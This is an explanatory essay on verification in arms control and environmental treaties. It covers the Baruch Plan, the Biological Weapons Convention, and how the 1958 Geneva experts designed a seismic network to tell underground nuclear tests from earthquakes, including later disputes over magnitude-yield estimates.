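# Verification technology as a precondition of arms control and environmental treaties, and what it implies for restricting AI

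## Verification and the claim that it must come first

Verification, in arms control and environmental treaties, means checking whether states keep their agreements. Governments fear that if they honour a limit while a rival secretly breaks it, they may end up worse off than if neither had agreed to it. They therefore often say that they will accept a limit only if they can check that others keep it. This easily leads to the stronger claim that the means of checking must exist before there can be a limit. People now also make this claim about proposals to restrict the development of artificial intelligence.

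Three treaty histories bear on the claim that verification must come first. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on nuclear weapon tests, and much of the argument concerned seismometers, which record ground vibrations and might reveal an underground explosion. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their launchers for long-range missiles, and each side counted the other's launchers by satellite. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Decades later, air measurements showed that someone was again producing CFC-11, one of the banned gases.

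### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate steps, as a speed camera illustrates. Monitoring means collecting and analysing signals about what a party is doing. The camera does this by measuring the speed of each passing vehicle and photographing the fast ones. Verification means judging whether the party broke the rule. An official does this by checking the photograph, the camera's calibration record and the law, which may exempt ambulances from the limit. Enforcement is the penalty, in this case a fine. Good monitoring does not guarantee a sound judgement or a penalty. Between states, enforcement is the weakest step, because no court can compel a great power and each government usually judges for itself.

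When a speed camera flashes, it has detected something going too fast. The picture identifies it as a private car and not an ambulance. Attribution means establishing who was responsible, and a number plate only partly does this, since the owner may have lent out the car. Treaty monitors can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. A seismometer may detect a tremor without showing whether it was an earthquake or a bomb. An air sample may prove that a banned gas is entering the atmosphere without showing which country it came from.

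Monitors also raise false alarms about parties that kept the rules and miss breaches by parties that did not. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, a camera set to fire at 51 will catch nearly every speeder, but measurement error means it will also flag some drivers who were doing 49. Raising the trigger to 65 would leave almost nobody wrongly flagged but would miss many speeders. Moving the trigger reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and only a better instrument reduces both. False alarms become a bigger problem when harmless events far outnumber breaches. A monitor that misreads one in a hundred of 10,000 innocent events a year will raise 100 false alarms, even if nobody cheated. Since no system catches every breach, governments speak of "adequate" verification, meaning the level of assurance they decide is enough.

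A state can do much of its verification without entering the other side's territory, using its own satellites, seismometers and other instruments, which diplomats call national technical means. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit the place in question. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds: short-notice visits to declared facilities, planned visits to watch the elimination of weapons, permanent monitoring of missile factories, and challenge inspections at places where there should be no weapons limited by the treaty. Inspectors, unlike satellites, need the host government's permission, and a government that lets them in may suspect them of spying.

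### Controls first or the ban first

The argument over whether verification must come first is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose, among other things, safeguards against violations. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which proposed an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once this system was in operation and the members had set penalties for violations. Baruch argued that nobody would believe in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

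The plan would have made inspection simpler by allowing only the authority to run dangerous plants. Inspectors who found anyone else running one would have found a violation, whatever the plant was for. Baruch also considered enforcement inseparable from the rest of the plan, and wanted to stop the Security Council's five permanent members from vetoing punishment for atomic violations.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

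Each side proposed the order that suited it. Baruch's order began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have given Washington secret information before it gave up anything. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn partway through and lost little. Gromyko's order would have disarmed the United States, then the only nuclear power, while Soviet scientists worked on their own bomb.

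The failure of the talks is poor evidence that verification was the real obstacle, because a government can demand or concede verification without wanting an agreement. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to add international control and inspection to the Soviet proposals, since the Americans were attacking them for lacking it. Stalin agreed. Yet forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American administration had also lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

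The dispute over whether verification must come first resurfaced in the test ban talks. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) recounts how President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system. Technical studies, Eisenhower wrote in a letter in April 1958, were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such studies as a way to delay an end to testing and argued that experts could not solve political problems. He relented a month after Eisenhower's letter, and the scientists met that summer.

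### Three versions of the claim

"Verification must come first" can mean different things, and evidence against one meaning may leave another untouched. Three versions are definite enough to test:

1. Without the technology there is no agreement.
2. The technology decides what an agreement covers.
3. Once the technology exists, agreement follows.

Under version 1, verification technology is necessary for an agreement. Any agreement that states made knowing they could not verify it is evidence against this version, and the evidence is stronger if the states were giving up something they valued.

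Version 2 predicts that a treaty's scope will match what instruments can detect. A treaty that limits something nobody can observe would count against it, and so would a treaty that leaves out something both sides can observe easily. If a treaty leaves something out because negotiators failed to agree on inspections that could have made up for weak instruments, the technology alone did not decide the scope.

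According to version 3, the technology is sufficient for an agreement, so years in which states could check a limit but still signed nothing would be evidence against it. If a government demanded more each time the instruments improved, that would also suggest that something else was preventing agreement.

These tests work only if one can judge how good the technology was without looking at whether governments signed. If "adequate" means "whatever came before a signature", versions 1 and 3 are true by definition and explain nothing. The useful evidence is physical, namely how small an explosion, what kind of missile or how many tonnes of gas an instrument could detect at the time.

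### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which is outside the three cases, is evidence against version 1. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons and toxins. It has no verification system, and its sponsors knew from the start that it would not have one in the usual sense. Britain had started the negotiation with a working paper of 6 August 1968, which is reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). In it, Britain conceded that verification "is not possible" for either chemical or biological weapons. Medicine needs the same organisms as a weapon would, and anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply in a makeshift laboratory.

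Britain proposed a ban on germ weapons anyway. An official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) explained in a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that an unverified ban was better than no ban. The official wrote that it was feasible, at least sometimes, to investigate a charge that particular people were doing a particular thing at a particular place, but that establishing that nobody anywhere was breaking the rules was out of the question. The British draft therefore relied on investigating complaints, in the hope that the risk of exposure would deter governments from using germ weapons.

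Several things made it easier to agree on a treaty without verification. President Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so a treaty required little new from the United States. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger relayed to Nixon the point that it would bind other countries to a position Washington had already taken. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. Nixon and Kissinger also seem to have wanted almost any convention finished quickly to clear the way for SALT I, according to Sims (2001) in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*. France, however, objected to the weak controls. Its representative abstained when the General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none, according to the Federation of American Scientists'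 online history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*.

The strict form of version 1 is therefore false, but the same British paper suggests a narrower form that still holds. A ban on producing chemical weapons was equally impossible to verify, and Britain did not propose one, because armies had used these weapons on a large scale and some governments thought they might need them again. According to the paper, states would probably not give them up without adequate verification. Biological weapons had no established record of use and inspired more disgust. On this reading, governments demand more verification the more they value what they are giving up, and the convention shows only that states will forgo verification when that value is low.

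The lack of a verification system also caused problems for the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. Complaints go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation, and Sims notes that no state had used the procedure in almost three decades. In April 1979 an accident at a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. The Soviet government blamed the outbreak that followed on contaminated meat. The United States rejected this explanation, citing evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. The two governments agreed that people had caught anthrax, but they had no accepted way to establish the cause and only exchanged accusations. A working group is still trying to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the group had much left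 to do before a December deadline, and lists compliance and verification among the topics.

A comparison of 31 arms control agreements also suggests that politics has a large influence on verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, using factors such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. However, the Biological Weapons Convention scored under 19, while START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, scored nearly 59. The researchers attribute such outliers more to the political conditions of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they measure the checks that states agreed to rather than those that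 technology would have allowed.

### Timeline

In 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to study how to detect nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban, which left underground tests legal. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. The Biological Weapons Convention and the SALT I agreements followed in 1972. The two superpowers signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In 1987 governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which, unlike the SALT agreements, provided for on-site inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground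 tests, opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, years after production was supposed to have ended.

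## How a seismic network was to tell explosions from earthquakes

If a nuclear device explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the radioactive debris, and the only sign that reaches other countries is a tremor. Earthquakes cause tremors too, and every year thousands of these are as strong as the tremor from a small bomb. The scientists who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 had to design a network that could distinguish a few explosions from all these earthquakes.

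### From a tremor to a finding

An explosion squeezes the surrounding rock, and the squeeze travels outward as a seismic wave. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that specialists in these years studied only the fastest kind of wave in detail, the P-wave (from "primus", because it arrives first). P-waves move through the Earth's interior much as sound moves through air.

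A station detects the wave if the wave shakes the ground noticeably more than the constant background noise from wind, surf and traffic. An instrument at a quiet site can therefore detect events that one at a noisy site would miss. The wave also weakens with distance, though not evenly. P-waves travel faster at depth, which normally bends them back up to the surface, but a layer in the upper mantle slows them and bends them downward. This creates a "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from the source, where the wave arrives faintly. (Soviet seismologists later put its limits at 1,100 and 2,500 km, according to Barth.) A station 3,000 km away may therefore get a clearer signal than one at 1,500 km.

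A detection starts as a wiggle on one station's record, and an analyst has to work out which wiggles at other stations came from the same event. Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those of a 1.7-kiloton test, so it is easy to match the wrong ones. Once the analyst has the right set, the arrival times give the location, because the wave reaches nearer stations sooner. Scoville, one of the American advisers at Geneva, reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the experts expected to place a five-kiloton event within a radius of about five miles, which is still an area of some 200 square kilometres.

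The analyst must also estimate the size of the event. Seismologists compute a magnitude from the height of the recorded waves and the distance they travelled, and each whole unit of magnitude means ten times more ground motion. Converting magnitude into kilotons is harder, because some types of rock transmit the shock much better than others. Jacobson and Stein cite an American government estimate from 1962 that a network able to detect a one-kiloton explosion in granite could detect nothing smaller than 14 kilotons in alluvium, which is loose sediment.

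None of these steps establishes whether the event was an explosion. In the spring of 1958 the United States already had a system to detect Soviet tests. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the system was 90 to 100 per cent certain to detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more, but could not identify them as nuclear.

### First motion

In 1958 both sides accepted only one identification test, which relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, pushing the rock ahead of them and pulling the rock behind. The ground therefore moves up first at some stations and down first at others, depending on their direction from the earthquake.

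One clear downward movement shows that the event was an earthquake, but upward movements at every station do not prove that it was an explosion, since all the stations may lie in directions where the earthquake pushed. Suppose that each station has an even chance of lying in a "pull" direction, independently of the others. With two stations, one earthquake in four would look like an explosion, and with five stations only one in 32. Real stations are not independent, but the calculation shows why the experts wanted several. Scoville reports that they settled on at least five stations with a signal strong enough to show the first motion, to rule out 90 per cent of earthquakes. Any event that could not be identified as an earthquake would remain under suspicion.

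Noise is a much bigger problem for this test than for detection. The first swing of the recorded wave is usually smaller than those that follow. If noise hides it, the analyst may take the second swing, which goes the other way, for the first, and so mistake an explosion for an earthquake. A careful analyst who suspects this will give no reading, so a station can detect a tremor and still not help identify it.

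One remedy is to spread out several seismometers at each station and add up their records, which reinforces the wave and partly cancels the noise. If the noise at each instrument were unrelated to the noise at the others, the signal-to-noise ratio would grow with the square root of the number of instruments, so replacing ten with a hundred would improve it about 3.2 times. In the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, an American panel estimated in January 1959 that the improvement would be only 1.5 to 2.5 times, presumably because neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise.

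The Soviet scientists wanted to use other features of the signal as well. The Western side refused, arguing that first motion was the only proven method. This was cautious, but it made the whole design depend on the faintest part of the record. A better method, based on slower waves that travel along the surface, came later.

### The Rainier test

The experts had little evidence even for first motion, because they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The United States had fired that 1.7-kiloton shot, called Rainier, in Nevada on 19 September 1957 to find out whether weapons designers could test without fallout. Rainier was not designed as a detection experiment, and it carried few instruments. But the government announced it in advance, and a number of seismological stations tried to record it without payment.

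According to Jacobson and Stein, stations out to about 1,050 km detected the Rainier shot, but only two did beyond that, the farther one at Fairbanks, Alaska, some 3,700 km away. The shadow zone would lead one to expect such a gap, although two stations are little evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, at first announced a maximum detection range of 400 km and corrected it only after seismologists protested. The corrected figure, in turn, overstated how easily the shot could be detected at that distance. Over 24 hours the Alaskan record shows many wiggles about as large as Rainier's, and an analyst who did not know when to look might well have missed the right one.

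Scientists drew different conclusions from this one test. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published replies from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Some were sure that instruments could detect underground explosions, while others thought that no general statement was possible. Estimates of how many stations the Soviet Union would need also varied. The chemist Harrison Brown thought ten would be enough, but Frank Press, a leading seismologist, warned that some explosions of two kilotons or more might go undetected even with a hundred. Researchers could test such opinions against a large body of records only much later. *Preliminary Study of First Motion from Nuclear Explosions Recorded on Seismograms*, by Healy and Mangan, used more than 300 seismograms from over 50 underground explosions to estimate how often first motion is visible at a given distance.

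### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958. The Western countries sent a single delegation led by James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its other members were the Americans Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence, John Cockcroft and William Penney from Britain, Yves Rocard from France and Ormond Solandt from Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, although Scoville recalls that only the Soviet one contributed anything of substance. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included the Nobel laureate N. N. Semenov, the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky and the senior diplomat Semen Tsarapkin.

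The only diplomats in the American delegation were junior ones, who came as advisers. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told reporters that he did not "anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance". Yet the government had chosen its three scientists to balance their views on a test ban: Lawrence opposed one, Bacher mildly favoured one and Fisk was considered neutral. Jacobson and Stein take this as a sign that officials knew the scientists' personal views might affect their technical judgements.

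The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in most environments. They concluded that stations could pick up the sound of a one-kiloton explosion in the air up to at least 30 km high. Under the oceans, sound from even a small explosion carries 10,000 km. Radio signals from a burst on or above the ground also travel far, though beyond 1,000 km they are hard to tell from lightning. Posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart could collect radioactive debris from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days, and aircraft could do it sooner. These methods make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a meteor or volcano can sound like a bomb, but neither scatters fresh fission products. None of these methods would work for a deep underground test.

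The amount of data also affected what the experts could agree on. When the Soviet scientists presented theoretical ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the lower figures with minor changes. The experts had no comparable set of measurements for underground explosions, and the seismic ranges remained a compromise between the two sides' interpretations of the Rainier test, chemical explosions and theory. They had no data at all on explosions in space and recommended no particular system for detecting them. They also gave little attention to cheating, and Hans Bethe, an American adviser, presented a supposed proof that decoupling would not work.

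Neither side would reveal how well its national system worked. Fedorov once tried to show that the Soviet system worked well by announcing that it had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer and giving the time of each. Washington had admitted to only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two devices had failed to explode, so the Western scientists concluded that the list must have come from some other source. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships may have been listening to American radio traffic.

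### Three networks

The experts then had to combine the methods in a network of "control posts", each equipped to record several kinds of signal. They considered three designs. The performance figures below are Western estimates, because the Soviet delegation never gave any for the network it proposed.

| Design | Number of posts | What set the spacing | Performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
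| Soviet | 100 to 110 | The range of sound waves from explosions in the air | Detects and identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt |
| American | About 650 | Readable first motion at five posts, for 1 kt | Detects and identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kt |
| Penney's | 160 to 170 on land, plus about ten ships | Mainly seismic needs, for 5 kt | Rules out about 90% of continental earthquakes at 5 kt and a small percentage at 1 kt |

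Fedorov spaced the Soviet posts by the range of sound waves and counted on existing earthquake observatories to help detect underground tests. The Western scientists trusted neither the observatories' equipment nor their records. Swapping a few wires in a seismograph makes it record an upward first motion as a downward one, so a government could disguise its own explosion as an earthquake.

The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter worked out the opposing design. They required that five posts detect the first motion of a one-kiloton explosion, which called for a network of about 650 posts. The Americans insisted that this was an analysis, not a proposal. Fedorov made it clear that Moscow would not accept such a network.

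On 5 August Penney, who led the British scientists, read out a compromise on behalf of the whole Western delegation. It used the same kind of analysis but raised the threshold for reliable identification to five kilotons. About 100 to 110 posts would stand on continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones. Each would have about ten seismometers and around 30 specialists. The posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and 1,700 km apart in quieter parts of the continents.

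The threshold has such a large effect on the number of posts because the area each post covers depends on the square of its range. If first motion is readable out to a distance r, each post covers an area of πr², and a network that puts every point in a territory of area A within range of five posts needs roughly 5A/(πr²) of them. Halving the range quadruples the number. The American design had about four times as many posts as Penney's, as one would expect if a one-kiloton explosion were readable only half as far away as a five-kiloton one. This calculation ignores oceans, local noise and the shadow zone, but it gives a fair idea of how many more posts each reduction in the threshold would require.

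The experts could work out how many posts a given threshold required, but choosing the threshold also depended on which secret tests would matter militarily. Washington was interested in small battlefield weapons and wanted a low threshold, but had never settled on a figure. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Penney's network would be an acceptable risk and got no answer. He suggested a report describing the strengths and weaknesses of all three networks, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. After six days without a formal meeting, the two sides agreed on 11 August to recommend a network along Penney's lines, which meant that a handful of scientists had chosen the threshold without instructions.

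Scoville saw Soviet acceptance of the network as a major political concession, because it would put 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory. He also argued that Moscow did not intend to cheat, since its scientists had pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, and a country planning to cheat would have welcomed a higher threshold. That argument is weakened by the network those scientists proposed, which by the Western estimate would have identified only one in twenty one-kiloton explosions.

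The conference ended on 21 August, concluding that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within stated limitations. A week later both governments asked the United Nations to circulate the findings, which it did as the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). Penney's network remained the basis for negotiations over the next three years, even though new data soon cast doubt on its capabilities. Nobody ever built it. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, judges from the performance of other networks that it would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 rather than 4. Richards and Zavales consider this about ten times better than what the United States was asking for by 1963. If they are right, the planned stations were good enough, and the weak point in 1958 was the method for interpreting their records.

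### What the experts left open

The report specified about 30 people for each post but not their nationality. Fedorov suggested that one or two "controllers" from the other side would be enough. The Western scientists refused to discuss this, calling it a political question. But they had rejected the existing observatories partly because a host government's staff could tamper with the wiring, so the performance they claimed for the network depended on who ran it.

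The report also assigned posts to continents without naming countries. This avoided the subject of China, whose communist government the United States did not recognise. Without posts in China, the network could not have covered parts of the Soviet border, and the Soviet Union might have tested on Chinese soil. The American experts had been told not to mention China and to ask for a "worldwide" system instead.

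Inspections were the most serious gap. The experts estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more would remain indistinguishable from explosions. If these were the tenth that first motion could not identify as earthquakes, the total of that size would be about 200 to 1,000 a year. The problem was far larger at one kiloton. Barth reports that the experts estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year above that size, an estimate that American seismologists more than doubled in 1959.

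Only a visit to the site could settle a doubtful case. Inspectors would search for recently used mine shafts, excavations and abandoned equipment, and might eventually have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the device had exploded still needed more than two months to find any radioactive material.

The report stated that the international control body "can send" a team to an event it could not identify, but did not settle who would order this. The Western scientists had wanted every suspicious signal above a certain size to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet Union wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for its members.

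## Why the 1958 agreement on detection came apart

The Geneva scientists had only one underground nuclear explosion to work from, the Rainier test. Within months the United States had set off more in Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests in Nevada. The series ended on 30 October 1958, the day before diplomats began negotiating a treaty based on the scientists' report. Two of its underground explosions, Logan and Blanca, were large enough to check the Geneva estimates properly. Logan was 5 kilotons. American scientists then put Blanca at 19 kilotons and later revised this to 22.

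### What Logan and Blanca changed

Seismologists estimate an event's magnitude by averaging readings from several stations. For Rainier they had averaged seven stations and got 4.25. Jacobson and Stein explain that the analysts had left out three more stations at similar distances, which had recorded nothing. For Logan and Blanca they had seventeen stations. The original seven alone gave magnitudes of 4.6 for Logan and 5.0 for Blanca, but all seventeen gave 4.4 and 4.8. The analysts concluded that the Rainier figure was also about 0.2 too high and lowered it to 4.06. Such an error is to be expected when a faint signal shows up only at the best-placed stations and the average ignores the rest.

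A drop of 0.2 in magnitude means the waves were only about 60 per cent as high as expected. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so analysts now had to pick out an explosion of a given yield from about twice as many earthquakes. The first motion of the wave was also smaller than the experts had assumed, and analysts decided that it had to be three times as high as the noise, rather than twice, before they could trust its direction.

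These findings created a problem for identification. A working group of seismologists had concluded that what the Geneva report claimed about identifying 5-kiloton explosions was true only of explosions of about 20 kilotons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk, who had led the Western scientists at Geneva, told senior officials on 30 December 1958 that the findings hardly affected detection.

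At 5 kilotons and above, the American government now expected at least ten times as many unidentified earthquakes as the Geneva experts had. Twice as many earthquakes would only double the number left unidentified, so most of the increase must have come from first motion being less effective at identifying them.

On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, gave the new findings to his Soviet counterpart, Tsarapkin. Eisenhower had insisted on telling the Soviets the truth, and the data would probably have leaked anyway. The findings caused a dispute because a draft that the West had submitted three weeks earlier required inspectors to visit every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more. With ten times as many unidentified events, there would be ten times as many inspections, and Tsarapkin accused the Americans of wanting that increase. Wadsworth brought no proposal for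 repairing the network. Jacobson and Stein suggest that State Department officials doubted whether the American agencies could agree on a reasonable one.

Two Soviet scientists replied in *Pravda* that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error. The margin was plus or minus 0.4, so they were right, and the Americans who first analysed the data had also thought the change insignificant. But this objection did not affect the finding about first motion.

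### The Berkner panel

The White House asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner, who headed a group of research universities, whether the network could recover its original performance. The panel estimated how much it would help to use larger groups of seismometers. In March 1959 it produced new figures for how many earthquakes worldwide the network would fail to identify each year.

| Estimate | Equivalent to 5 kt or more | 10 kt or more | 20 kt or more |
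|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 20 to 100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, with the Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved network, with the Hardtack II data | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The figure of 60 for 20 kilotons falls within the range that the experts had given for 5 kilotons, and in this sense the threshold had risen from 5 to 20. The improved network would have had 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and its analysts would have used other signs besides first motion. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel also considered unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, and thought these could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events.

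The panel emphasised how little anyone knew. It asked for more than $52 million for research over two years, at a time when the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The money went into Project Vela, which transformed seismology. The panel also expected detection to improve with further research. Soviet diplomats had been saying the same since January, but used this as a reason not to discuss the new data at all.

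### Romney's estimate

On 28 January 1959, Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the evaluation of the new data, gave the Senate a more pessimistic estimate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of these in the Soviet Union and China (Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600). According to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent by the early 1970s that the true number in those two countries was approximately zero.

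Romney's estimate depended on how many earthquakes there are of each size, how small an event the network could reliably detect and identify, and what magnitude a given explosion produces. He was too pessimistic about all three. He estimated that there were about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected the planned network to be reliable down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but seismologists would now expect even a sparser network to be reliable down to 3 to 3.5.

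The near-zero figure relies partly on hindsight, because it depends on a way of identifying explosions that seismologists had not yet developed in 1959. Romney was right that first motion was a poor method. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, call the new American information erroneous. That is too sweeping, because the Americans had found a real weakness in the Geneva design, although they then greatly overestimated how many suspicious earthquakes would result.

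### One magnitude, three yields

The relation between magnitude and yield became important to the treaty in February 1960, when the United States proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to a yield of about 19 or 20 kilotons. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, which gives about 19 kilotons for magnitude 4.75.

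Seismologists later derived other formulas from many more explosions. The table compares them, using the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote.

| Formula | Based on | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 5 kt explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Early Nevada tests | 19 kt | 4.4 |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Later Nevada data (1981) | about 10 kt | 4.5 |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan (1992) | 2.5 kt | 5.0 |

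A treaty with this threshold would therefore have restricted the Soviet Union far more than either side realised. American officials would have believed they were allowing Soviet tests of up to 19 kilotons, but a 3-kiloton test at the site the Soviet Union later used would have broken the treaty. The same error made earthquakes seem a bigger problem than they were. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so there are about four times as many above magnitude 4.4 as above 5.0.

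The formulas differ partly because the rock around the explosions differs, and partly because the Earth's interior weakens the waves more under some regions than under others. An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia. Soviet scientists reported that the waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. The American physicist Albert Latter did not believe them because they had given no details, but their report was about right by the later formulas. American scientists had their own evidence in December 1961, when Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico, produced stronger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan explosion.

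### Technical Working Group 2

For most of 1959, the Soviet Union refused to let scientists discuss the new data. It agreed that autumn, and Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading the two main delegations. The Americans had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. Fedorov treated those estimates as binding, and Jacobson and Stein infer from his delegation's conduct that it could not accept any finding that made detection look harder than in 1958. The American scientists had no equivalent orders, but they knew how much their government cared about control, and Fisk said they had been as careful and conservative as they could.

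The delegations first argued over the instrument. Most of the American readings came from the Benioff seismograph. The Soviet scientists argued that this was not the instrument specified in 1958, so its readings were not evidence about the planned network. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English versions of the 1958 report described the instrument differently, and that each side thought the specification matched its own instrument. The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet interpretation and ran it in Oklahoma beside one like those used in Hardtack II. When a small earthquake occurred, the new instrument recorded the earthquake's first motion considerably less clearly than the other did. This was only one earthquake, but it was evidence against the suggestion that the instrument the Soviets wanted would have given better results. The Soviet delegation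 still rejected the data.

They also disagreed about which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude every station in the shadow zone, where waves arrive faintly, and two stations in southern California whose readings seemed too low. Excluding them raised Blanca's average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney and the mathematician John Tukey accused him of discarding valid data. Riznichenko had a physical reason for distrusting the shadow zone, but the magnitudes were meant for comparing explosions with earthquakes, so the exclusion would have been fair only if seismologists had treated earthquakes the same way.

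These choices led to two different lines through the data from five American explosions. Barth gives the American line as M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one as M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists first put the number at 7,400, then at 3,000 in their final report. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

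The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92 at one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures. The comparison is rough, because seismologists used several magnitude scales that did not quite agree, and the delegations argued about those too. But it suggests that each side's figure was off by about the same amount, in the direction that suited that side.

The two lines do not fully explain the gap between 25,000 and 3,000. A difference of 0.55 in magnitude changes the number of earthquakes by a factor of about 3.5, but the two counts differ by a factor of more than eight. The delegations must also have disagreed about how common small earthquakes are, and they had very little evidence on this. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Extending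 them to the Soviet Union involved more uncertainty than the change caused by Hardtack II, and he thought Americans had overemphasised the issue.

Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists were arguing insincerely, or that anyone had told the Americans to exaggerate. The British government was keener on a treaty than Washington was, and its small delegation wrote a separate report that accepted most of the American conclusions but not those on magnitude and the number of earthquakes.

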